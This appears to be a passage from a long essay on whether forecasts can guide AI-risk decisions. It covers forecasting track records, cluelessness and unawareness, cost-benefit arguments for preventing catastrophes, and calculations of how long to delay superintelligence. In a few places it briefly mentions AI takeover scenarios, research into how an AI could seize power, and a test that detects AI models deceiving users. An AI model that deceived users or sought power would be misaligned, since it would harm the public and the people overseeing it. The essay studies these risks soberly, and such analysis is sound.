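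Forecasters also tended to adjust too little as the horizon grew. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more gave estimates for longer horizons that were too low by this arithmetic. Over a century the same risk would reach 88%, so the mistake would matter even more.

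The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put it at 11% over 25 years and the others at 18%, so the specialists scored better when no nuclear war came. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A single run of history can't show whether the specialists understood the danger or everyone was lucky. The same problem affects every existential risk, because the people who give a catastrophe the lowest probability have the best record until it happens.

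### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI have gone wrong over much shorter periods. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with proven records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to have known answers, out of 172 in total.

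Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was about 0.01 million. Individual forecasters did no better overall than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

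Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how well the best AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert forecast in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

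Forecasts about AI can be too high as well as too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Looking about a year ahead, their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on a set of hacking tasks (62%, against an actual 82%) and slightly too high on a set of software problems (88%, against 81%). They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world, underestimating the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion) and overestimating the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2%, against about 0.6%).

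### What these checks can't test

A forecast can't be checked until the period it covers has passed, so Tetlock and colleagues estimated accuracy over longer periods by fitting curves to their results and extending them. Shortly after the 50-year mark, the forecasters' projected scores on border questions are as bad as those of someone who always answers 50%. The nuclear specialists' projected scores are still much better than that after a century. But these projections assume that the world will keep changing in much the same way, and most people who worry about AGI do so because they expect it not to. Some outcomes may be easier to foresee than the path to them, but nobody has scored forecasts of outcomes centuries away.

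The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' short-range accuracy, measured on the first 38 questions, and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Participants with good short-range records disagreed about the longer range, so their records gave others no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones.

Even a perfect record of predicting events wouldn't show that people can predict what an intervention will change. The nuclear specialists of 1997 gave Pakistan an average 58% chance of openly going nuclear within five years, and it did so in 1998. To know whether tougher sanctions would have prevented this, they would have had to compare what happened with what would have happened under those sanctions. Medical researchers can make such a comparison for bednets by studying villages with and without them, but there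 is no second Earth with unregulated AI to study alongside a regulated one.

People also change their behaviour in response to interventions. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that, for this reason, a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose a safety test has reliably predicted which AI systems will cause accidents. If regulators begin to require a pass, companies will train their systems to pass it, and the test may stop predicting accidents.

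Finally, an effect can be easy to foresee but hard to evaluate. A diplomat might correctly predict that a treaty will delay AGI by ten years and have no idea whether the delay will be good for people in the year 7000.

### Cluelessness and ordinary uncertainty

Unforeseeable effects don't always make a decision harder, because opposite effects often seem about equally likely and cancel out in a forecast. For example, a careless driver seems about as likely to run over the future founder of a world government as the founder's chief opponent.

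In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves calls this situation "simple cluelessness" and considers it harmless. The serious problem is "complex cluelessness", in which reasons conflict and there is no principled way to weigh them. Most writers now use "cluelessness" to mean the complex kind.

Saving children from malaria could be an example. The survivors may make their country richer, and richer countries may be more peaceful. A larger and richer population may also burn more fuel and develop dangerous technologies sooner. Researchers can study the mechanism behind each of these effects, whereas nobody had evidence about which person the driver would hit. But they can't work out which effect will be larger after a thousand years.

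We can represent this state of mind with a range of probabilities. Suppose an act will either save a million lives or end a million in the long run, and the evidence is compatible with any probability from 40% to 60% that it will save them. The expected effect then ranges from a loss of 200,000 lives to a gain of 200,000.

Now suppose the act will also certainly save 1,000 people this year. If the long-run effects balanced exactly, these 1,000 lives would be reason enough to act. Under cluelessness they aren't, because the expected effect still ranges from a loss of 199,000 lives to a gain of 201,000. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. Choosing 50%, the middle of the probability range, doesn't solve the problem. The act would save an expected 1,000 lives at 50% but lose an expected 1,000 at 49.9%, and the person deciding has no good reason to prefer one figure to the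 other.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the probabilities in their case for AI safety are rough, but argue that so much is at stake that work for the far future will still be the better choice on any reasonable estimates. This is a good answer to doubts about how much good the work does, but not to doubts about whether it does good or harm, because higher stakes increase the possible loss as much as the possible gain. They also think it far too pessimistic to suppose that attempts to help are as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is plainly right about searching for asteroids, but less clear for safety research that may also speed up AI.

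### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Someone who is clueless about distant consequences can list the effects that worry her, but she may also be unaware of the most important possibilities because nobody has thought of them yet.

Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. Bringing forward the scientific and industrial revolutions may have been the most important thing anyone could have done, but she would probably never have thought of it. She might instead have supported the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force. Estimating probabilities more carefully wouldn't have helped her, because science as we know it wasn't among the options she was considering.

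She was missing what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration, one that would radically change the worth of her plan. Such considerations can reverse a conclusion more than once. A utilitarian in a hurry to settle the stars may read "Astronomical Waste" and decide to put safety before speed. She could change her mind again if she thinks that careful people who slow down will leave the technology to reckless ones. She could change it once more after considering MacAskill's point that another civilisation might replace ours if we died out.

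After several such reversals, her confidence should depend on how many crucial considerations remain undiscovered and how likely each is to reverse the verdict. If *n* remain, and each has an independent probability *p* of reversing it, the chance that her present verdict matches the final one is ½[1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*n*]. If *p* is 10%, this chance is 76% with three considerations left and 55% with ten. If *p* is 30%, it is 53% with three left.

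As long as *p* is below one-half, the present verdict remains slightly better than a coin toss, which might satisfy someone who multiplies small advantages by enormous stakes. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote about unawareness in 2025, doubts that we can rely on even a small advantage, because the possibilities people have thought of may be a biased sample. New technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, which suggests that the missing considerations tend to count against intervening. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, which suggests the opposite. We can't assume that these two biases are equally strong, so unawareness again leaves us clueless about whether to intervene.

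### A single entry for everything unknown

Greaves and MacAskill suggest dealing with unawareness by adding "something I haven't thought of" to the list of outcomes and giving it a probability and a value like any other. They see unawareness as similar to ordinary ignorance. A doctor who prescribes a standard drug acts reasonably even if the patient turns out to have an allergy that nobody could have detected. Similarly, they think, a decision can be rational given what people have thought of so far, even if a later discovery would have changed it.

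It is hard to choose an average value for the unknown outcomes. Suppose the known outcomes have a total probability of 70% and an average value of +10, so they contribute +7, and the unknown ones have the remaining 30%. The act is worth doing only if the unknown outcomes have an average value above about −23, and otherwise it does harm. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has explained how to find this number for the far future, and that any precise figure would be arbitrary.

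Past experience can sometimes be used to estimate how much to allow for unforeseen problems. A builder whose last fifty projects ran 20% over budget for unforeseen reasons can add 20% to the next estimate without knowing what will go wrong. Thousand-year forecasts can't be corrected this way because there is no record of completed projects of that length.

The best reply is that a decision depends only on how the options differ. Most of the surprises of the next million years will happen whether or not a donor makes a particular grant, so they don't affect the comparison. This reply is convincing for acts whose effects soon fade, but much weaker for preventing extinction, which determines whether anyone will be there to experience the surprises.

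### Keeping options open

If nobody knows which future is best, it seems wise to avoid ruling any out. Many longtermists recommend preventing extinction and permanent dictatorship because either would take away almost all later choices. The benefit of being able to choose later, with better information, is called option value.

A simple case shows when this works. Suppose settling space is equally likely to have a value of +100 or −100, and staying on Earth has a value of zero. If people must decide now, the expected value is zero whether they settle or stay. If they can wait until they know whether settlement would be good, they will settle only if it is, and the expected value is +50. More generally, if they choose correctly with probability *q*, the expected value is 100*q* − 50. At 60% it is only +10, and at 50% the option is worthless. If the people who eventually decide are wrong more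 often than right, perhaps because they profit from settlement while others suffer from it, keeping the option open does harm.

DiGiovanni separates the question of whether it is good for our descendants to have more options from the question of whether a given policy would provide them. More options might not be good, because descendants who can do great good can also fill other star systems with suffering. Even if more options are good, a given policy may not provide them. A pause in AI development, for example, would keep options open if everybody observed it, but might close them if it handed the lead to a government that wanted permanent power.

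Greaves and MacAskill suggest that someone who isn't sure that human survival is good can work to prevent permanent dictatorship instead of extinction. But it is hard to do this without also changing the risk of extinction. An agreement to divide control of AI among several countries would make a world dictator less likely, but it might also raise the risk of extinction by making war between those countries more likely. Someone who can't tell whether a higher risk of extinction is good or bad for the far future can't tell whether the agreement is good or bad for it either.

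The strongest point in favour of keeping options open is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If humanity's survival turns out to be a mistake, somebody may still be able to correct it, but if its extinction does, there may be nobody left to try. This is a good reason to be wary of irreversible steps in general. It doesn't establish which policies would prevent them, or what to do when every available policy, including doing nothing, risks something irreversible.

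### Leaving the decision to wiser people

Another remedy is to give later generations more knowledge and money and better institutions, and let them work out what to do. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800. The altruist couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but might have guessed that it would be good to promote peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions. Tomasik thinks promoting these may have been among the altruist's best options, and may be among ours too.

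DiGiovanni replies that a strategy that has worked for two centuries might not work for the whole future. Peace and good institutions helped people become rich enough to develop advanced AI, and nobody yet knows how that will turn out. The argument about options also applies here, since someone who can't tell whether it is good for our descendants to exist has little reason to think it good for them to be powerful.

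This objection is stronger against giving people power than against helping them understand their situation. If ten crucial considerations remain, each with a 10% chance of reversing our verdict, and philosophers discover seven of them, the chance that our verdict is right rises from 55% to 76% on the earlier calculation. The research might cost no more than a few salaries. But nobody knows how many considerations remain, and the people who use the results may not be the ones who paid for them. Research into how an AI could seize power may help a company prevent it, but may also help a would-be dictator plan something similar.

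### Acting on what can be foreseen

The remaining remedy is to decide using only the effects people can judge. Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed a version of this, called bracketing, in 2025. Someone who is clueless about the long-run effects of bednets would "bracket out" those effects and buy the nets because they save children now.

The answer can depend on how she divides up the effects. Suppose a new fertiliser will save 1,000 people from hunger this decade. Over the next century, its pollution will kill between 2,000 and 10,000 people, and the wealth it creates will save between 2,000 and 10,000. The net effect is between 7,000 lives lost and 9,000 saved. If she sets aside the wealth, the fertiliser does harm whatever the exact figures. If she sets aside the pollution, it does good. If she sets aside the whole century, it saves 1,000. DiGiovanni argues that the most defensible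 way of dividing effects also leads to opposite answers like these.

A defender could set aside everything after the date when forecasts stop being useful. That is less arbitrary than choosing between pollution and wealth, though Tetlock's results suggest that the date would vary greatly between subjects. A better reply is that the alternatives are worse. If we cannot judge an act by its total effects, then people may do anything they like as far as those effects are concerned. It would be strange if this also removed the reason to rescue 1,000 people who are about to starve. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer claim to choose the act with the best consequences overall, only to have done some good that she could identify.

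### Should a donor pay for alignment research?

Suppose a donor is considering a $10 million grant for research on making AI systems follow instructions reliably. Reliable systems are safer and easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has had both effects. Safety researchers helped develop it, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular products.

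The donor might estimate that the research would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by one to three in a million, because developers would have better control of their systems, but also increase it by up to four in a million, because powerful systems would arrive sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare. The net effect could then be anything from a reduction of three in a million to an increase of three in a million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the result ranges from 300 million lives saved to 300 million lost. These figures are invented, but they show why a vast future can't justify the grant. A larger population widens the range but leaves the sign of the net effect just as uncertain.

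Some of this uncertainty is ordinary, and she can reduce it. Within about three years, she could find out whether companies had used earlier research of this kind to build more capable products. She could also look for a project with less commercial value, such as a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users. If that project would reduce the risk by 0.5 to 1 in a million and increase it by at most 0.2 in a million, it would do more good than harm under every combination of her estimates, although its greatest possible benefit is a third of the first project's.

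Better estimates of these two effects would still leave out other kinds of considerations. For example, *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with reliably obedient AI could make its rule permanent. If so, success at alignment would make an accidental takeover less likely but a lasting dictatorship more feasible. A donor who hadn't read that argument might have counted every improvement in control as a benefit, and there could be equally important arguments that nobody has made.

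None of the remedies removes this last difficulty. If she adds an entry for unknown outcomes, she has to invent its value. Alignment could keep options open by preventing a takeover or close them by helping a dictator. Paying for a year of further study makes sense if the grant can wait, but AI companies may not wait. Rejecting the proposal doesn't help either, because the effects of not funding the research are just as hard to trace over 5,000 years.

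She can still have good reasons to fund the deception test. She may think human survival is more likely than not to be good, while accepting that she can't fully defend this judgement. Or she may set the distant future aside and ask whether the test would make AI safer over the next twenty years, a period over which forecasters have at least sometimes done better than chance.

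## What changes when only people now alive are counted

If an AI catastrophe could kill most people alive today, that may be reason enough to spend far more on preventing one. The case for reducing AI risk may therefore not depend on the far future. A donor who funds AI safety for the sake of the next twenty years doesn't have to know what will help people thousands of years from now. But people who ignore the far future may still disagree with longtermists about how much to spend and how long to wait.

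### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

US government agencies routinely decide how much to spend on saving lives, for example by making roads safer. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the agencies' method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They conclude that the United States should do much more to prevent them, even if future generations don't matter.

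One calculation starts from Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. Five billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

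They price reductions in this risk using the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay for slightly lower risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

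Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, such as prototype vaccines and a network that checks wastewater for new germs. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

If the programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. That benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

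Nobody has measured the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by imagining a huge collection of worlds consistent with everything we know about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the whole programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would fall short if the true figure were much lower than their estimate. The AI portion, at $10 billion, has far more room for error, since it breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in 65,000.

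Another weakness is that Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which could include a takeover that left most people alive. If only half of those catastrophes killed five billion people, the total risk would be about 12% instead of 17%, and the programme would have fewer deaths to prevent. The argument also assumes that safety research makes AI safer overall, though this is easier to check over ten years than over 5,000.

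### What present citizens would not pay for

If 100 trillion people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 100 billion lives in expectation, which would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government that reasoned this way could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a very small chance of causing extinction. It could also build underground colonies whose residents never have contact with the outside world and train to rebuild civilisation. It might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley think no democratic government could keep up such a policy, because most citizens care about future generations only to a limited extent.

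Refuges show the difference most clearly. A bunker for a few thousand people fails an ordinary cost-benefit test because it would save hardly anyone now alive, but its occupants might be the only people left to continue the species. Shulman and Thornley would let governments build refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government would be justified in spending $1.65 billion a year.

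The two approaches also imply different ways to divide a fixed budget. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Nuclear war is therefore about half as great a danger as AI for people now alive, but only about a hundredth as great for someone concerned only with existential catastrophe. A war could, however, also leave the survivors more vulnerable to other dangers.

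Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best measures are justified under either approach and each further measure has less risk left to remove. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Better laboratory practices might halve the first chance, and better detection might halve the second. The first measure adopted would then remove half a percentage point of risk, and the second only a quarter of a point.

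This is plausible, but "almost as much" may not satisfy a strong longtermist. If the more expensive policy reduced risk by just 0.01 percentage points more, it would save another ten billion lives in expectation on the 100-trillion estimate. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is that longtermists can't get a democracy to adopt that policy, and that they have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want.

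### How long to wait for superintelligence

People can weigh the cost of safety programmes against their own safety. But if superintelligence is delayed, some of them could die from diseases that it might have cured had it arrived earlier.

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom held that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion equally valuable years, a ten-million-year delay reduces its value by 1%, and a 1% risk of extinction reduces its expected value by the same amount. Since the galaxies will last for many billions of years, any delay that people could realistically cause is trivial by comparison.

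If only people alive today are counted, and safe superintelligence would end most deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk that AI kills everyone by at least about 0.75 percentage points. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of about 16 months, compared with ten million years when future people are also counted.

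The required reduction is smaller when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the AI catastrophe. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's delay has to reduce it by only about 0.38 percentage points.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that superintelligence ends most deaths as soon as it arrives, that a failed launch kills everyone, and that all deaths are equally bad whatever the person's age. It also excludes children born during the delay and assumes that the delay has no other effects.

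If superintelligence can prevent only half of deaths, the required reduction falls to about 0.38 points a year. If it can prevent nearly all deaths but the cures take ten years to reach people, that wait hardly changes the required reduction, because a year's delay still moves every cure back by a year.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can change the result more. Most people who die in a given year are old. If superintelligence cured their diseases without stopping ageing, they might live another ten years on average, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. A year's delay would then need to reduce the risk by only about 0.19 percentage points to break even. If superintelligence also stopped ageing, an 85-year-old would have as many centuries left as a child, and the required reduction would return to about 0.75 points.

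The ten-million-year figure for the long horizon also leaves out the other dangers humanity would face during the delay. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7.4% a century from everything except AI, or 0.077% a year. If superintelligence would end those dangers, as some supporters of the time of perils hypothesis expect, each year of delay reduces the expected value of the future by 0.077%. Lowering AI risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about 13 years, not ten million. A person who counts every future generation should still be willing to wait about ten times as long as one who counts only people now alive.

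In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) also weighed the dangers of waiting against the danger of launching, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to live longer should accept even more risk, so sharing safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger. For example, a leader willing to take a 20% risk won't launch a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone, but will launch it if a new technique cuts the chance to 15%.

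### Bostrom's calculation for existing people

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

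(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33.3%.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year and calculates the delay that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. The first four rows of the table show his results for a risk that falls by 10% of its current level each year. The last row repeats the first calculation with a different death rate.

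| What the calculation includes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with some aversion to risk | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
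| Years of life only, with 0.75% of people dying each year | No delay | 11 years | 20 years | 25 years |

Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. About 0.75% of people actually die each year now, and the rate among people alive today will rise as they get older. His model therefore counts about three times too many deaths in the first few years of waiting.

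The assumed death rate matters most in the middle of the table. When the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year and 80% of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also loses about two points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, the loss is only 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for about 11 years. The longest delays in the last row are somewhat too long, since more of today's people will be dying each year by then. But Bostrom's finding that the best delay is usually short depends a good deal on his death rate.

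Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion is also mild. Without discounting, a person with the preferences he assumes would refuse a coin toss between dying now and doubling her remaining life, but would accept if the prize were 2.6 times her remaining life. He takes this attitude to risk from research in health economics, but many people with 40 good years ahead of them would surely refuse a coin toss between dying now and having 104.

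People also differ greatly from the average. About one in ten 85-year-olds dies within a year, so a very old person who cared only about herself could reject a year's delay unless it cut the risk by almost ten percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, the threshold is about 0.07 points. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should therefore allow less delay. However, a grandmother may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren. And if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, everyone could accept a much longer delay.

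The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists and before it is widely deployed, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years at that stage, sometimes after speeding up development to reach it sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan requires a company to hold back a finished and extremely valuable system while its rivals catch up, and Bostrom acknowledges that the leading companies are only a few months apart.

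Bostrom doesn't claim his results support any particular policy. A pause could drive research into military programmes or less careful countries, and the authority that enforced it might become tyrannical. A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would nevertheless cite it as a case for going faster, although it leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people isn't the view he would endorse overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so the calculation includes him, and he fears that AI may kill him before he is 65.

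### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that researchers used the time to improve alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. His argument resembles Bostrom's case for pausing late, although Amodei wants to slow down before AGI arrives.

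He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. So he has to weigh the same harm from delay as Bostrom does. If the slowdown postponed the end of most deaths by one year, about 62 million more people would die, and if it postponed it by two years, about 124 million would.

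How much a delay must reduce the risk to benefit people now alive depends on the starting risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month because he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. If the risk starts at 10%, a one-year delay benefits people now alive if it brings the risk below 9.3%, and a two-year delay does so if it brings the risk below 8.6%. Halving the risk would be more than three times the reduction needed for a two-year delay to benefit them.

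If the AI risk starts at 1%, someone who counts only people now alive could justify a delay of only 16 months to eliminate it completely, so they would reject a two-year delay. Someone who agreed with them about every fact, including the estimate of 0.077% a year for other dangers, but counted all future generations would support the two-year delay if it removed about a sixth of the AI risk.

A slowdown may lead to fewer deaths than these figures suggest. Amodei wants AI to improve more slowly, but he doesn't want to stop training models, and doctors could keep using the ones they have. A delay at one company also wouldn't delay the whole industry by the same amount. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had also promised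 to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If the six-week postponement delayed superintelligence by six weeks for everyone, about seven million people would die in that time, and the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.09 points. If rivals carried on as before, far fewer people would die because of the delay, but the danger from rivals' systems would remain.

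Waiting also doesn't make AI safer by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. According to The Straits Times, he also said that the delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those fixes may be valuable, but their number doesn't show how much closer anyone is to aligning a superintelligence.

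Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China, because the United States isn't far enough ahead to slow down for that long on its own. At the present death rate, about 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay is worth it for people now alive as long as it brings the risk below about 14%. If the risk starts at 5%, the delay would not be worth it for them even if it eliminated the risk.

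## Whether long-run concerns crowd out present harms

Someone who cares only about people now alive can still think experts talk too much about AI catastrophe, because AI is already harming some of those people. A biased hiring program may have kept a woman from getting a job this year, and a swindler may have used a cloned voice to empty her father's bank account. Critics complain that concern about the long run draws attention, money and legislation away from harms like these, and that it helps the companies building AI.

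Each complaint could be true without the others. A country's newspapers might cover only extinction while its hiring laws are excellent, and talk of superintelligence might attract investors without reducing anyone's concern about fraud. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending money to prevent an AI catastrophe for the sake of people alive today, so the complaints also don't simply set present people against future ones.

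### Attention

The best-known complaint that long-run concerns draw attention away from present harms is Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Many researchers and ethicists had told the journal that they found the "doomsday talk" frustrating. The editorial ended by calling for serious discussion of "actual risks", but this wording presupposes that a possible future catastrophe is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. A smoker's chance of lung cancer is an actual risk before she falls ill, and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe would be one too, if the estimate is right.

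Existential risk gained attention that year. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the subject reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November. This doesn't show that other harms lost attention, because the release of ChatGPT could have increased interest in both.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits, each through five headlines with short opening texts. A fourth group read no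 headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how significant they would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

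| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

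If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The seventh, the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, fell, but the drop narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. Participants also consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

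Participants rated the impact of existential risks about as highly as that of immediate risks. This is strange if they had human extinction in mind, and it suggests that the impact question worked poorly. A ten-point scale may have too small a range to show how much worse extinction is than a serious harm.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or fraud. But a participant can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a newspaper that gives front-page space to one risk has less for the others. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly accepts the result as evidence about individuals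 but notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

### Money and laws

Legislatures have limited time, so long-run concerns could displace work on present harms there even though survey participants can worry about both. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but objects to the "outsized attention" that AGI and superintelligence receive while highly capable models already need governing. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, objects more strongly, calling AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle.

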